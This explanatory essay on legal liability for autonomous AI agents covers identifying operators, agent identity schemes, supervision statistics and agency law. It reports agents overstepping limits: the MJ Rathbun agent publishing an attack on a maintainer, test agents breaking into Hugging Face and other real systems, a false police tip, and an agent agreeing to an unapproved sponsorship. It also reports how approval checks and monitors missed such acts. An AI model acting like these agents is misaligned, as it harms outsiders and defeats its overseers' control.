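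The operator also shared the SOUL.md file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions and not back down when it was right. Its only firm rules were not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it contained none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. Some lines had human spelling mistakes and others read like AI text. The operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and championing free speech had entered the file.

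Shambaugh gave 75% odds that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it. The research and the long posts had come too quickly for a person working by hand, and the prose was very different from the operator's misspelled statement. He gave 20% odds that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human posed as an agent. These are the victim's own guesses, though he also set out the evidence against his favoured explanation. The operator had an obvious reason to play down their role, and could have made up the whole account, including the SOUL.md file.

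The only activity logs came from GitHub, so outsiders couldn't check the messages between the operator and the agent, or who wrote which instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* still lists the deployer as unknown and the underlying model as unidentified. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

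### Applying the operator test to MJ Rathbun

Before the operator wrote in, the test of benefit and control didn't identify anyone. Somebody had presumably started the agent and so had some control over it, but nothing showed how that person benefited. A cryptocurrency named after the agent appeared within two hours of the story going viral. If the agent's owner had launched it, the benefit would have been money, but Shambaugh thought opportunistic strangers were more likely to have done so. The only company that anybody could easily find was GitHub, which hosted the agent's account and blog and could have removed both. People could complain to GitHub, but it wasn't an operator because it didn't define the agent's features, any more than the shop's hosting company does.

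The operator's message changes this a lot. By their own account, they started the agent, gave it its purpose, could send it instructions at any time and let it keep running after the harm, which makes them the frontend operator. Their only benefit was the interest of watching an experiment, but the owner of a pet dog is its keeper even though they earn nothing from it. The thin supervision doesn't count against this conclusion, because they had some control available and turned it down. The agent was reporting back and, it seems, asking what to do, and the operator told it to stop asking.

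The dispute about who wrote the attack doesn't change whom Shambaugh would sue. If the operator ordered it, they are liable for their own deliberate act, and the operator test isn't needed. If the agent produced it unprompted, the same person counts as the operator under the test. The answer does affect which kind of liability applies, and probably how much sympathy the operator deserves.

No model provider clearly qualifies as a backend operator. The operator used different providers' models on different days, so it is hard to say that any one provider continuously defined the agent's features, and nobody knows whose model wrote the post. Switching hid the agent from the providers and weakened any claim against them.

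Shambaugh still has no name to put on a lawsuit. The operator published on the agent's blog, which shows that they hold its keys but not who they are. A court order to GitHub might produce an email address and connection records, which might or might not lead to a person. If they did, he would have to rely on defamation law, since strict liability does not normally cover harm to reputation.

### Why the trail breaks

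The operator did nothing technically difficult to stay hidden. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) observes that many online services identify their users only by a pseudonym. Even a perfect record of what an account did may therefore lead only to an invented name. The most useful records, the instruction files and the messages, were on the agent's own machine, and the operator chose which to release. An agent that runs an open model on a private computer leaves no records with a host or a model provider.

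A model provider can give only limited help in tracing an agent. It normally knows which customer to bill for each request, but a customer may have many agents running at once. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to link independent requests to its public service into one agent's session. It can do this for Claude Code because it makes that agent software as well as the model. Anthropic also cannot tell whether a model's instructions are actually carried out, so some of the financial trades it saw may have been simulations.

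Suppose the supplier asked the shop's model provider what had happened to the database. If the supplier could name the shop, the provider could find the account and perhaps some alarming requests. But it could not reliably tell which requests came from the subagent that did the damage, or whether a command to delete records ever reached a real database. If the supplier could not name the shop, the provider would have to search all its customers' traffic, and the supplier might not know which provider to ask.

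The firms that agents visit mostly cannot verify whom an agent represents. In *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, Stojan (2026) cites a finding by Arkose Labs, a security company, that 97.7% of the agent sessions it classed as legitimate carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose has a commercial interest in the problem, and its figure depends on how it sorts legitimate sessions from bad ones. In Arkose's February survey of 300 business leaders, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

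### Number plates for agents

Most proposals would give agents some form of identifier. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes one that is attached to selected outputs, such as purchases, and links them to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. It could also carry an "agent card" with further information about the system. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifying each instance, meaning one user's copy of a system with its own history of interaction. User accounts can't do this, because they only separate one user's activity from another's. An instance identifier could also help show that an outsider had hijacked the system.

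Chan and colleagues add the step that matters most for liability, which they call identity binding. Someone checks the identity of a real person or company and links it to the agent or its actions. The linked person or company need not be fully responsible for the agent. It could be a manager who reviews the agent's work, or an insurer that has agreed to answer for part of it.

Such identifiers are most useful to victims who never chose to deal with the agent. With them, Shambaugh could have asked whoever held the name instead of spending six days investigating. The shop's supplier would benefit less, because it already knows the shop and would mainly learn which subagent made the change.

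Engineers are working on several ways to identify an agent and who is behind it. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* presents a draft specification that ties an agent to an internet domain name, with certificates and a public log so that others can check the registration. The registration shows which domain an agent belongs to, but an investigator would still have to find out who is behind the domain. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, joined a project in July 2026 to build a lasting identity layer that shows who stands behind an agent. According to *Agents of Chaos*, the US standards agency NIST made agent identity a priority in an initiative it announced in February 2026.

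Standards for identifying AI agents are not settled. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes discussions at a San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Existing login standards have not always distinguished a program from one running copy of it. When an agent starts a subagent, it is unclear how much the service on the other end needs to know about either.

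Governments already keep some registers, but these mostly list systems and services rather than running agents. The European Union's register lists certain high-risk AI systems and their providers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that an entry is not connected to what the system does once it is running, and that most agents probably fall outside the register. China requires public-facing AI services to file with a regulator, and Singapore's cybersecurity agency requires organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents, according to *AI Identity* (2026). A hobbyist's agent like MJ Rathbun would probably not appear in any of these.

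Legal scholars want registers that list the agents themselves. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a proposal by Werbach for tiered registration modelled on company law, in which the basic tier gives each agent a unique identifier. The paper's own scheme would also link each agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define the agent's authority. This would record two of the facts in the table that are hardest to establish, who is behind the agent and what they allowed it to do, but somebody would have to update the documents as the agent's work changed.

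### Privacy and evasion

Flanagan's main worry is that identifiers would let different services combine what they know about a person. People may use agents to manage an illness, look for affordable housing or find a new job without their employer noticing. An agent's requests can reveal more than browsing does, because they may include the person's aims and limits. An instruction to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets the person to a secret job interview reveals much more than a record of visits to airline websites. Flanagan also points out that a service can often check whether an agent has permission to act without learning who gave it.

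Chan and colleagues have a partial answer. An agent can be linked to a person without publishing the person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action. Number plates work in much the same way, but anyone who sees the same number in several places can connect the sightings. Giving the agent a different number for each service would prevent that, but the intermediary would know all the numbers and become an attractive target for thieves and governments. The loss of privacy seems small for a purchasing agent that acts for a shop, but it is much larger for an agent that runs somebody's private life.

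Evasion is the more serious problem for tracing, because the people victims most need to find have the strongest reason to hide. Chan and colleagues note that users can strip identity data from an agent's output and may be able to remove watermarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged in November 2025 that agent identity schemes were too early in development to show whether they would work at scale, and listed tampering and circumvention among the difficulties.

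*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes to deal with evasion by requiring agents to present registered credentials for economically significant actions and requiring businesses to check them. This could work well against an agent that openly identifies itself as an agent, as MJ Rathbun did, if platforms for code and blogs also had to check credentials. But the proposal deliberately puts no new burden on humans who deal on their own behalf, so an operator who wants to stay hidden could have the agent pose as a human customer. The business would then have to recognize the customer as an agent before it could ask for credentials.

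## Checking whether anyone could supervise the agent in practice

Once the supplier has found the shop owner, it still has to show that she was careless. It will naturally complain that she left the agent alone for three weeks, and she will naturally answer that nobody could have watched it. The strength of her answer depends on what kind of control she had. Control covers several things that the driver of a car usually has together, but someone using an AI agent can have some without the others.

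### Three kinds of control

The legal right to direct an agent is the right to decide what it does and what it may not do. The technical power to stop it is the ability to end the program or cancel the accounts it depends on. The practical capacity to notice is the ability to find out that something is going wrong in time to stop it.

The driver of an ordinary car has the right to choose the route, can brake, and can see the cyclist in front of him. The shop owner also has the right to direct her agent, and she could shut it down from her phone in a minute. But she did not know that a subagent was changing the supplier's records, so she had no reason to shut the agent down.

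The supplier has no right to direct the agent, but it can cancel the login and will probably be the first to notice problems in its own database.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem in British and European regulation. The rules assume that the people working for a regulated firm know the risks of its activities and can control them. Reed and colleagues cite Fraser and Suzor's argument that accountability is only coherent if the responsible party has the knowledge and ability to control at the same time. An agent weakens both because it chooses its own means. The shop owner had the right to forbid every step her agents took, but she knew about hardly any of them.

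### How closely people watch their agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy measured how much people supervise agents in practice. It used whole Claude Code sessions, where almost all of the work is programming. It also used a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that thousands of customers had built on Anthropic's public service. Claude classified the data because privacy limits prevented staff from inspecting it themselves.

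In Claude Code, the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and then fell slightly. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic suggests that users were also coming to trust the agent more and giving it more ambitious work.

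Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions had all actions approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by the 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

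That seems plausible, but the interruptions may not do much to protect outsiders. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much (17%). They were mostly trying to get their own work done well. A shop owner who watched her agent for the same reason would notice if it bought the wrong coffee, but might well miss what it was doing to the supplier.

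People were also less involved in harder tasks. On the simplest ones, such as editing a line of code, 87% of tool calls showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Involvement falls partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who give the agent more freedom.

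The agent partly made up for this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions help only if somebody is there to answer them, and Anthropic concedes that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

The study probably overstates how closely people supervise an agent like the shop owner's. The Claude Code figures come from interactive sessions, where someone has just typed a request, and even the very long stretches lasted less than an hour, while her agent ran for three weeks. Software engineering also made up nearly half of the tool calls on the public service, and programmers can often check the code by running it.

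The data cover one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 and put average use at 20 hours a week, but that figure doesn't show how much of the time anyone was watching. The autonomy study also cites a 2025 survey of practitioners, not limited to Anthropic's customers, in which Pan and colleagues found that agents in commercial use tended to be simple and supervised by humans.

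### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the shop's agents together take one action every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day. If a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, reviewing a day's actions takes 72 hours, which would fill eight-hour shifts for nine people. At $20 an hour, the shop owner would pay $1,440 a day to supervise an agent that saves her $500 a month.

A reviewer would probably also need more than thirty seconds for anything difficult. To judge whether a command is safe to run on a supplier's database, for example, the reviewer has to know something about the database.

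So nobody can sensibly check every action, but few actions can do lasting harm. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the shop's agents would take about 69 irreversible actions a day, which the owner could review in 35 minutes. The share might be higher for a purchasing agent, since some orders are hard to cancel, but one person could still manage the reviews.

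Picking out the 69 is the hard part, because a program has to do it and a command that corrupts a customer record may look much like one that corrects a delivery address.

### Approval fatigue

People who approve a long run of harmless requests tend to stop reading them closely, a problem called approval fatigue. A human check can therefore be in place without preventing much. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of the agent's requests for permission.

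If 93% of the requests were harmless, a careful user would accept just as many, so that figure does not prove that users are inattentive. Many experienced users turn the requests off altogether, which is more telling because it suggests they no longer find them worth reading. Reed and colleagues, citing experimental work on overreliance, see a clear risk that people will rubber-stamp whatever an AI system suggests.

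The nine reviewers would have the same problem. Each would look at 960 actions per shift, so if one action in 10,000 were dangerous, a reviewer would see one about every ten working days. Few people would still be reading properly after approving about 10,000 harmless actions.

Anthropic's alternative is to have a second AI model check the riskier actions before they run. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also let through 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user, for example by treating a general request to tidy up as consent to a destructive step.

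If the shop's agents had such a checker and it performed equally well, it would wrongly block about 35 actions a day. The owner could review those in 17 minutes, whereas reviewing every action would take 72 hours. But about one in six oversteps would still get through. That rate comes from a small sample of 52 cases, and Anthropic warns against using the checker in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

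The checker can also stop the agent without her. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code halts and asks the human what to do. If it is running without a screen where someone could answer, it ends the process. An owner who is asleep or serving customers can therefore have some protection if she installed the checker beforehand.

### Laboratories that noticed late

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found out late that their own models had acted against outsiders. AI laboratories ought to be unusually good at supervising agents, because they build the models, keep the records, employ security staff and can halt a test whenever they like.

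In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during internal tests of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had already seen unauthorised messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

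After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI's security team repaired the affected system and the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know how significant the messages between agents were. By 11 July, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI investigated after a new alert on 19 July and linked its agents to the intrusion the next day.

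OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In the worst one, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the tests, knew that a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

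The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Even this search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic came across in August in a set of records it had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At 30 seconds per flagged transcript, one person would have needed about 38 years of full-time work to do the review.

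In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed some milder cases. In one, on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and had never reached investigators. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

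The laboratories throughout had the right to direct these agents and the power to stop them, but they took much longer to discover what the agents had done than to decide to stop. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident.

But for the most part, the laboratories could have watched these agents much better than they did and noticed the problems earlier. OpenAI's staff saw several of the signs but failed to put them together. Anthropic found its first three incidents within two days of starting to look, and it acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It has since built a monitor that watches for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that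 the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

These cases are better evidence of how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed, even when the people responsible for it are experts, than of how often ordinary agents misbehave. They are a poor guide to frequency because most of the serious ones came from tests in which testers switched off the usual safeguards and told models to break into things, while a purchasing agent does much more routine work.

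They also leave liability unsettled. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, wrote in August that nobody could yet say who is liable when an agent breaks into a company without a human telling it to. The operator is at least easy to name here, since each laboratory ran its own model for its own purposes.

### "I could not have watched it"

Some laws bar the defence that an AI system acted on its own, but the shop owner's excuse is about what she could have done herself. She might mean that she could not have checked every action, which is true of almost everyone who runs a busy agent. That should not help her much, because supervision doesn't require checking every action. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. The company sells agents and would benefit from rules that don't demand constant approval,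 but the number of actions a busy agent takes supports its argument on this point.

She might instead mean that no reasonable arrangement would have alerted her in time. This is a much better excuse, and whether it holds depends on how fast the damage happened.

Suppose the subagent spent four days altering records, and most of the $100,000 loss came on the last day, when the supplier's final clean backup expired. A daily list of the outside systems her agents had changed would have alerted her days before then. The excuse fails if a careful shopkeeper would have set up such a list.

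Suppose the subagent ruined the database with a single command. A daily list would not have helped, and a person watching the screen could have stopped the command only if the agent had to wait for approval. Her excuse would then be true of watching the agent, but she could still have prevented the harm by limiting what it could do before it started. For example, she could have asked the supplier for a login that can place orders but not change records. Such limits matter more when an agent can do damage quickly.

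The excuse that nobody could supervise the agent is weakest for people who could have done so but chose not to. For example, the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun told it to stop asking what to do.

### The duties to choose, monitor and maintain

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended duties of care that fit this analysis fairly well. Finding 16 would require operators to choose a system suited to the task and to their own skills, monitor it, and maintain it. An operator who carelessly breached one of these duties would be liable for the resulting harm.

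The duty to choose is the most awkward for the shop owner. She assembled the agent herself and let it start subagents, though she may not have known how to check on them. A ready-made purchasing service with fixed limits might have suited her skills better. The duty to monitor would cover the daily list and any alerts. The duty to maintain would cover installing updates and, arguably, withdrawing logins the agent no longer needs.

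She can only monitor what the software shows her. Finding 17 therefore gives producers a duty to design, describe and market their products so that operators can meet their own duties. If the agent software could not show her that subagents existed, its maker would have breached this duty. That would help her answer the complaint that she failed to monitor, though the supplier could still ask why she chose software that showed her so little.

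The group also wanted to stop anyone from benefiting from missing records. Producers would have to build in logging where logs are typically essential for working out what happened and the cost is proportionate. If the logs did not exist, or the victim could not get reasonable access to them, a court would presume the facts they were needed to prove, unless the defendant showed otherwise.

If the agent software kept no record of commands, and the supplier therefore could not prove that the shop's subagent had issued the damaging one, the court would presume that it had. If the shop owner had to pay as a result, she could try to recover the money from the software's maker. The group would also have reversed the burden of proving fault where it was disproportionately difficult and costly for the victim to establish what care the operator owed and that she had not taken it. The shop owner would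 then have to show what she did to supervise the agent, and it would be a weak argument that nobody could have watched it.

### Whether launching the agent was itself the fault

If monitoring the agent really was impossible, the supplier can also argue that the shop owner was careless to launch it knowing this. People blame a driver who falls asleep at the wheel if he set out exhausted, even though he could not steer while asleep. On this view, the more convincingly she shows that nobody could have supervised the agent, the worse her decision to start it looks.

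It is difficult to establish what a supervisor could have foreseen. Reed and colleagues point out that people are not automatically responsible for everything their human agents or machines do, and that responsibility depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took. They also cite Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is transparent or explainable.

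The shop owner could have predicted that an agent with a login and a vague goal might do something she would not have wanted, but not that a subagent would corrupt this particular database. Whether she was at fault depends largely on which of these a court asks about. If knowing that agents sometimes go wrong is enough, everyone who launches one is careless, and fault liability becomes strict liability in effect.

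The best reply to the supplier is that its argument would count against nearly all useful delegation. People delegate work so they don't have to watch it. The shop owner does not follow her delivery driver around or check each entry her accountant makes. An agent that takes 8,640 actions a day is useful largely because no human has to look at them. The supplier's rule would also treat a user who caps spending and reads a daily summary as no better than one who does neither, so nobody would have a reason to take care.

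This reply defeats the supplier's argument in its broad form, but it does not show that launching an agent is always fine, because people who delegate to humans rely on other protections. The delivery driver has a licence, could lose his job, and knows without being told that he should not drive through the supplier's wall. Reed and colleagues consider agents less predictable than employees because agents do not reach decisions as humans do, and they add that reliable information about an agent's reasons is not available. Someone who replaces a driver with an agent loses some of these protections and needs to replace them.

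A narrower rule would be easier to defend. A user would be careless if she launched an agent that could do serious harm before anyone was likely to notice, when she could have reduced that harm with little effort or expense. Under this rule, a court would look at how much damage the agent could do between checks.

Suppose the shop's agent can place orders but cannot change the supplier's records, has a spending limit of $300 a day, and sends the owner a summary that she reads each evening. She sees almost none of its actions, but this is ordinary delegation because it can waste only about $300 before she can step in. If the same agent has a login that lets it alter any record, which it doesn't need to buy coffee, and she doesn't check on it for three weeks, the whole database is at risk.

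She would still have a defence if she could not reasonably have known what the login allowed. Suppose the supplier let every trade customer change its records and never told them. Then she probably wasn't careless in giving the login to an agent, and under fault liability the supplier would have to bear the $100,000 itself.

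## Attributing what subagents do and the tasks an agent sets itself

The supplier can also try a claim of vicarious liability, which doesn't depend on the shop owner's own carelessness. If she had employed a human buyer who corrupted the database on the job, many legal systems would make her pay for the buyer's mistake. For an AI agent, the claim depends on whether the law will treat the agent as acting for her, which seems less natural the more subagents there are between her and the damage.

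### One instruction, 156 agents

Suppose the shop's agent starts five subagents, each of those starts five more, and each of those starts another five. One instruction has then led to 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 running agents.

| Round | Agents | An instruction on the way to the database | The shop owner's connection to these agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | Keep stock cheap | She knew of this agent and started it |
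| First | 5 | Lower what we pay for coffee | She authorised them in general terms by leaving subagents switched on |
| Second | 25 | Find out whether this supplier has overcharged us | She could have foreseen them if the manual said that subagents can start others |
| Third | 125 | Sort out the wrong prices on the March orders | She could have foreseen that they might exist, but hardly what they would do |

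Each instruction is a fair reading of the one above it, but small misunderstandings add up, and a subagent can end up editing another company's records. Suppose each handover has a 95% chance of passing on what the shop owner wanted, and later agents never correct an error. An agent in the third round is four handovers away from her, so it has about an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of doing what she wanted. On average, about 23 of the 125 agents in that round would be working on something she didn't want.

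Information also gets lost as reports pass back up the chain. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) asks whether a subagent should report only to the agent that created it or also to the human at the top. If each agent summarizes its subagents' reports in one line, the shop owner reads a single line about the work of all 155.

### Authority, employment and frolics

American law has detailed rules for chains of human helpers. The usual reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the *Restatement*, an agency relationship begins when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so.

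Much of a helper's authority is unspoken. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, and then picks up the phone. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although the post office charges $75. The assistant probably has the authority to do this, because a reasonable person in that position could believe the boss had agreed to it. By the same test, an instruction to "keep stock cheap" covers switching to another brand of coffee but not editing a supplier's records, since no sensible buyer would think the shop owner had agreed to that.

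An employer can be liable for acts she never authorised, as long as they fall within the scope of employment. Under the Restatement's test, quoted in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior 2020), an act falls outside that scope if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. If a shop's buyer secretly lowers the supplier's prices to save the shop money, the shop owner is probably liable, because the buyer did it for the shop, even though it was forbidden.

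Courts call a small departure from the job a detour and a large one a frolic. If the bakery's driver goes two streets out of his way for a sandwich and hits a cyclist, he is on a detour and the bakery is liable. If he takes the van to the coast for the afternoon, he is on a frolic, and the bakery's vicarious liability ends.

If the shop owner instead hires an outside firm as an independent contractor to do her buying and lets it choose its methods, she is generally not liable for how it does the work. Courts distinguish contractors from employees largely by who controls how the work is done. The same edit to the supplier's records could therefore cost her $100,000 or nothing, depending on which kind of helper made it, and much of the disagreement about AI agents is about which kind they resemble.

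According to Kolt's summary of the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only if something the principal has said or done gives the agent good reason to believe the principal consents, or if, in an emergency, the agent cannot reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests. A properly appointed subagent acts for the principal too, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. So if the shop owner lets her buyer hire a clerk, and the clerk carelessly ruins the supplier's records, the supplier can claim against the shop owner, and she can claim against the buyer. If she had forbidden helpers, the supplier could still argue that the buyer was careless to let a stranger use the login.

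The shop owner can also become liable through her own conduct. She might ratify the act, for example by keeping the discount after learning that her agent had lowered the supplier's prices. She might also choose or supervise her helpers carelessly. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, divide this carelessness between the levels of the tree. If the human chooses the first agent badly, that is negligent selection. Once that agent starts choosing others, the complaint against the human is more likely to be negligent supervision.

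### What is missing when the helper is software

Software cannot agree to act for anyone, and under the Restatement an agent must be a person or an organisation that can hold rights and owe duties. A human agent who exceeds her authority risks losing her pay, being personally liable for the deal and sometimes owing punitive damages. Software faces none of these risks. Desai and Riedl point out that a program has no awareness of such penalties, so rules that rely on the fear of them do not work on it.

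The supplier's main problem is that nobody can sue an AI agent. A careless human buyer is personally liable for the damages, and vicarious liability adds an employer who can afford them. An AI agent has no assets and can't be held liable, so only the principal is left to pay. Lior treats this as a reason to hold principals liable rather than as a flaw in the comparison with employees. That seems right, since the victim of a penniless employee also needs the employer's money.

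The difference is greatest in the middle of the chain, where the shop has 31 programs with others working under them. In a human organisation of this shape, those 31 would be people, and each would answer to somebody for the work done under them.

All 156 agents use the shop owner's accounts and work towards her goal, so it makes more sense to treat the whole tree as one helper. If her responsibility faded with each round, she could reduce it further by allowing a fourth. No court would accept a large bakery's argument that one of its drivers was too far down the organisation chart to count. The number of rounds still affects what she could have foreseen, and therefore whether she was careless.

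Companies have already tried to deny responsibility for what their software does. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline later argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument. Desai and Riedl, who describe the case, worry that talking about software as if it were a person will encourage such defences. California's AB 316, which became law in October 2025, bars developers and users from relying on an AI system's autonomy as a defence in itself. But the law does not settle how to divide responsibility between developers and users, as Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI*.

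### Judging a machine by a human standard

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed a way around the missing consent. Under finding 18, somebody who uses autonomous technology as others would use a human helper should be liable for it to the same extent that they would be vicariously liable for the helper. The group did not think machines needed legal personality for this. It wanted to prevent people from becoming less accountable by replacing an employee with a machine.

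The shop owner's liability would then depend on where she lives, because the proposal copies each country's existing rules on vicarious liability. She could often escape liability under the German and Austrian rules, but an American employer cannot once the employee is at fault and acting within the scope of employment.

Vicarious liability usually also requires a wrong by the helper, so a court needs some standard for judging what a machine did. Finding 19 applies the standard for human helpers until machines do better than humans. After that, it compares the machine with similar available technology that the operator could be expected to use.

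Suppose a careful clerk garbles one record in 10,000, the shop's agent one in 50,000, and the best rival agent one in 200,000. The shop's agent makes a fifth as many errors as the clerk, but it may still fall short if a small shopkeeper should have bought the rival. The supplier would need performance figures to argue this, and there may be none for an agent that the shop owner put together herself.

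A bigger difficulty is that courts judge a person's particular act, not an error rate. AI agents may make fewer mistakes than people overall but occasionally make one that no clerk would, such as wiping a database to fix a price. That is plainly careless by the human standard. But if courts compare the agent with other machines instead, the shop owner can reply that comparable agents sometimes do the same thing. The switch could therefore lower the standard for strange mistakes, even if it raises the standard for others as technology improves. It would be safer to keep the human standard as a minimum and add the technological one on top.

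### Finding the principal behind the agent

Before applying any of this, a court has to decide whose helper the agent is. One method, which Lior illustrates with Israeli agency law, is to ask who sent the agent on the task. This is hard to apply when the agent set the task itself, because nobody sent it. Lior prefers to look at the whole relationship and ask who was most involved with the agent and best able to supervise, monitor and direct it. Early in a technology's development, this will more often be the designer, programmer or manufacturer, and later the owner or operator.

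Lior gives the example of a security robot that runs over a small child in a shopping mall's car park. The mall is the likely principal because it chose the patrol route and could monitor the robot from a distance. If the designer knew about the fault and failed to update the software, the designer is a principal as well. Both are then liable for the whole loss, so the court doesn't have to decide which of them had slightly more control, which the expert group's rule for two operators would require.

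The shop owner is in much the same position as the mall, except that she was badly placed to monitor her agent.

Kolt is wary of tests based on control, because if people are liable only for agents they control, they can protect themselves by controlling them less. Kolt would instead ask how able each party was to prevent the harm and what resources it has to put things right. Relevant evidence includes access to safety tests and the power to change the agent's design. Responsibility will often fall on the companies that make the model or the agent software, since a shopkeeper has neither the test results nor much money.

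The worry about incentives is sound, but it is less of a problem for Lior than it first appears, because Lior's test includes the ability to direct an agent, which people keep even if they don't use it. The operator of MJ Rathbun would still count as its principal despite supervising it so little. Kolt's reference to resources is harder to defend as a way of identifying who is responsible. Considering resources helps victims get paid, but two firms that made the same mistake shouldn't owe different amounts because one is richer.

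### Drift and the agent's log

Lior and Yao disagree about whether an AI agent can go on a frolic. Lior says it cannot because, unlike a human servant, it has no private life in which to act for itself and is an agent from the moment somebody switches it on. Lior sees its typical fault as too much loyalty. For example, one writer whom Lior cites often saw humanoid robots, asked to touch the left ear with the right hand, try to reach it through the head. In Lior's view, the principal is liable for everything an AI agent does, including whatever the 125 agents in the third round come up with.

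Yao borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains acting together in terms of plans that fit into each other. Yao does not claim that software really shares plans with people, only that the comparison helps to locate where a piece of work left the plan its user had accepted. The paper distinguishes three situations:

- In **tool use**, the human controls each step, as with a search engine. Ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings apply.
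- In **joint planning**, the human either sets the goal and leaves the steps to the agent, or carries out what the agent recommends. An agent that chooses its own steps resembles an independent contractor, so its user is not automatically liable for them.
- In **autonomous drift**, the agent replaces the goal with one nobody gave it. Yao treats this as a frolic. The user's liability ends, and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design.

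In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Although he had never agreed to the sponsorship, Yao counts it as joint planning rather than drift, because it was a way of getting him into the event.

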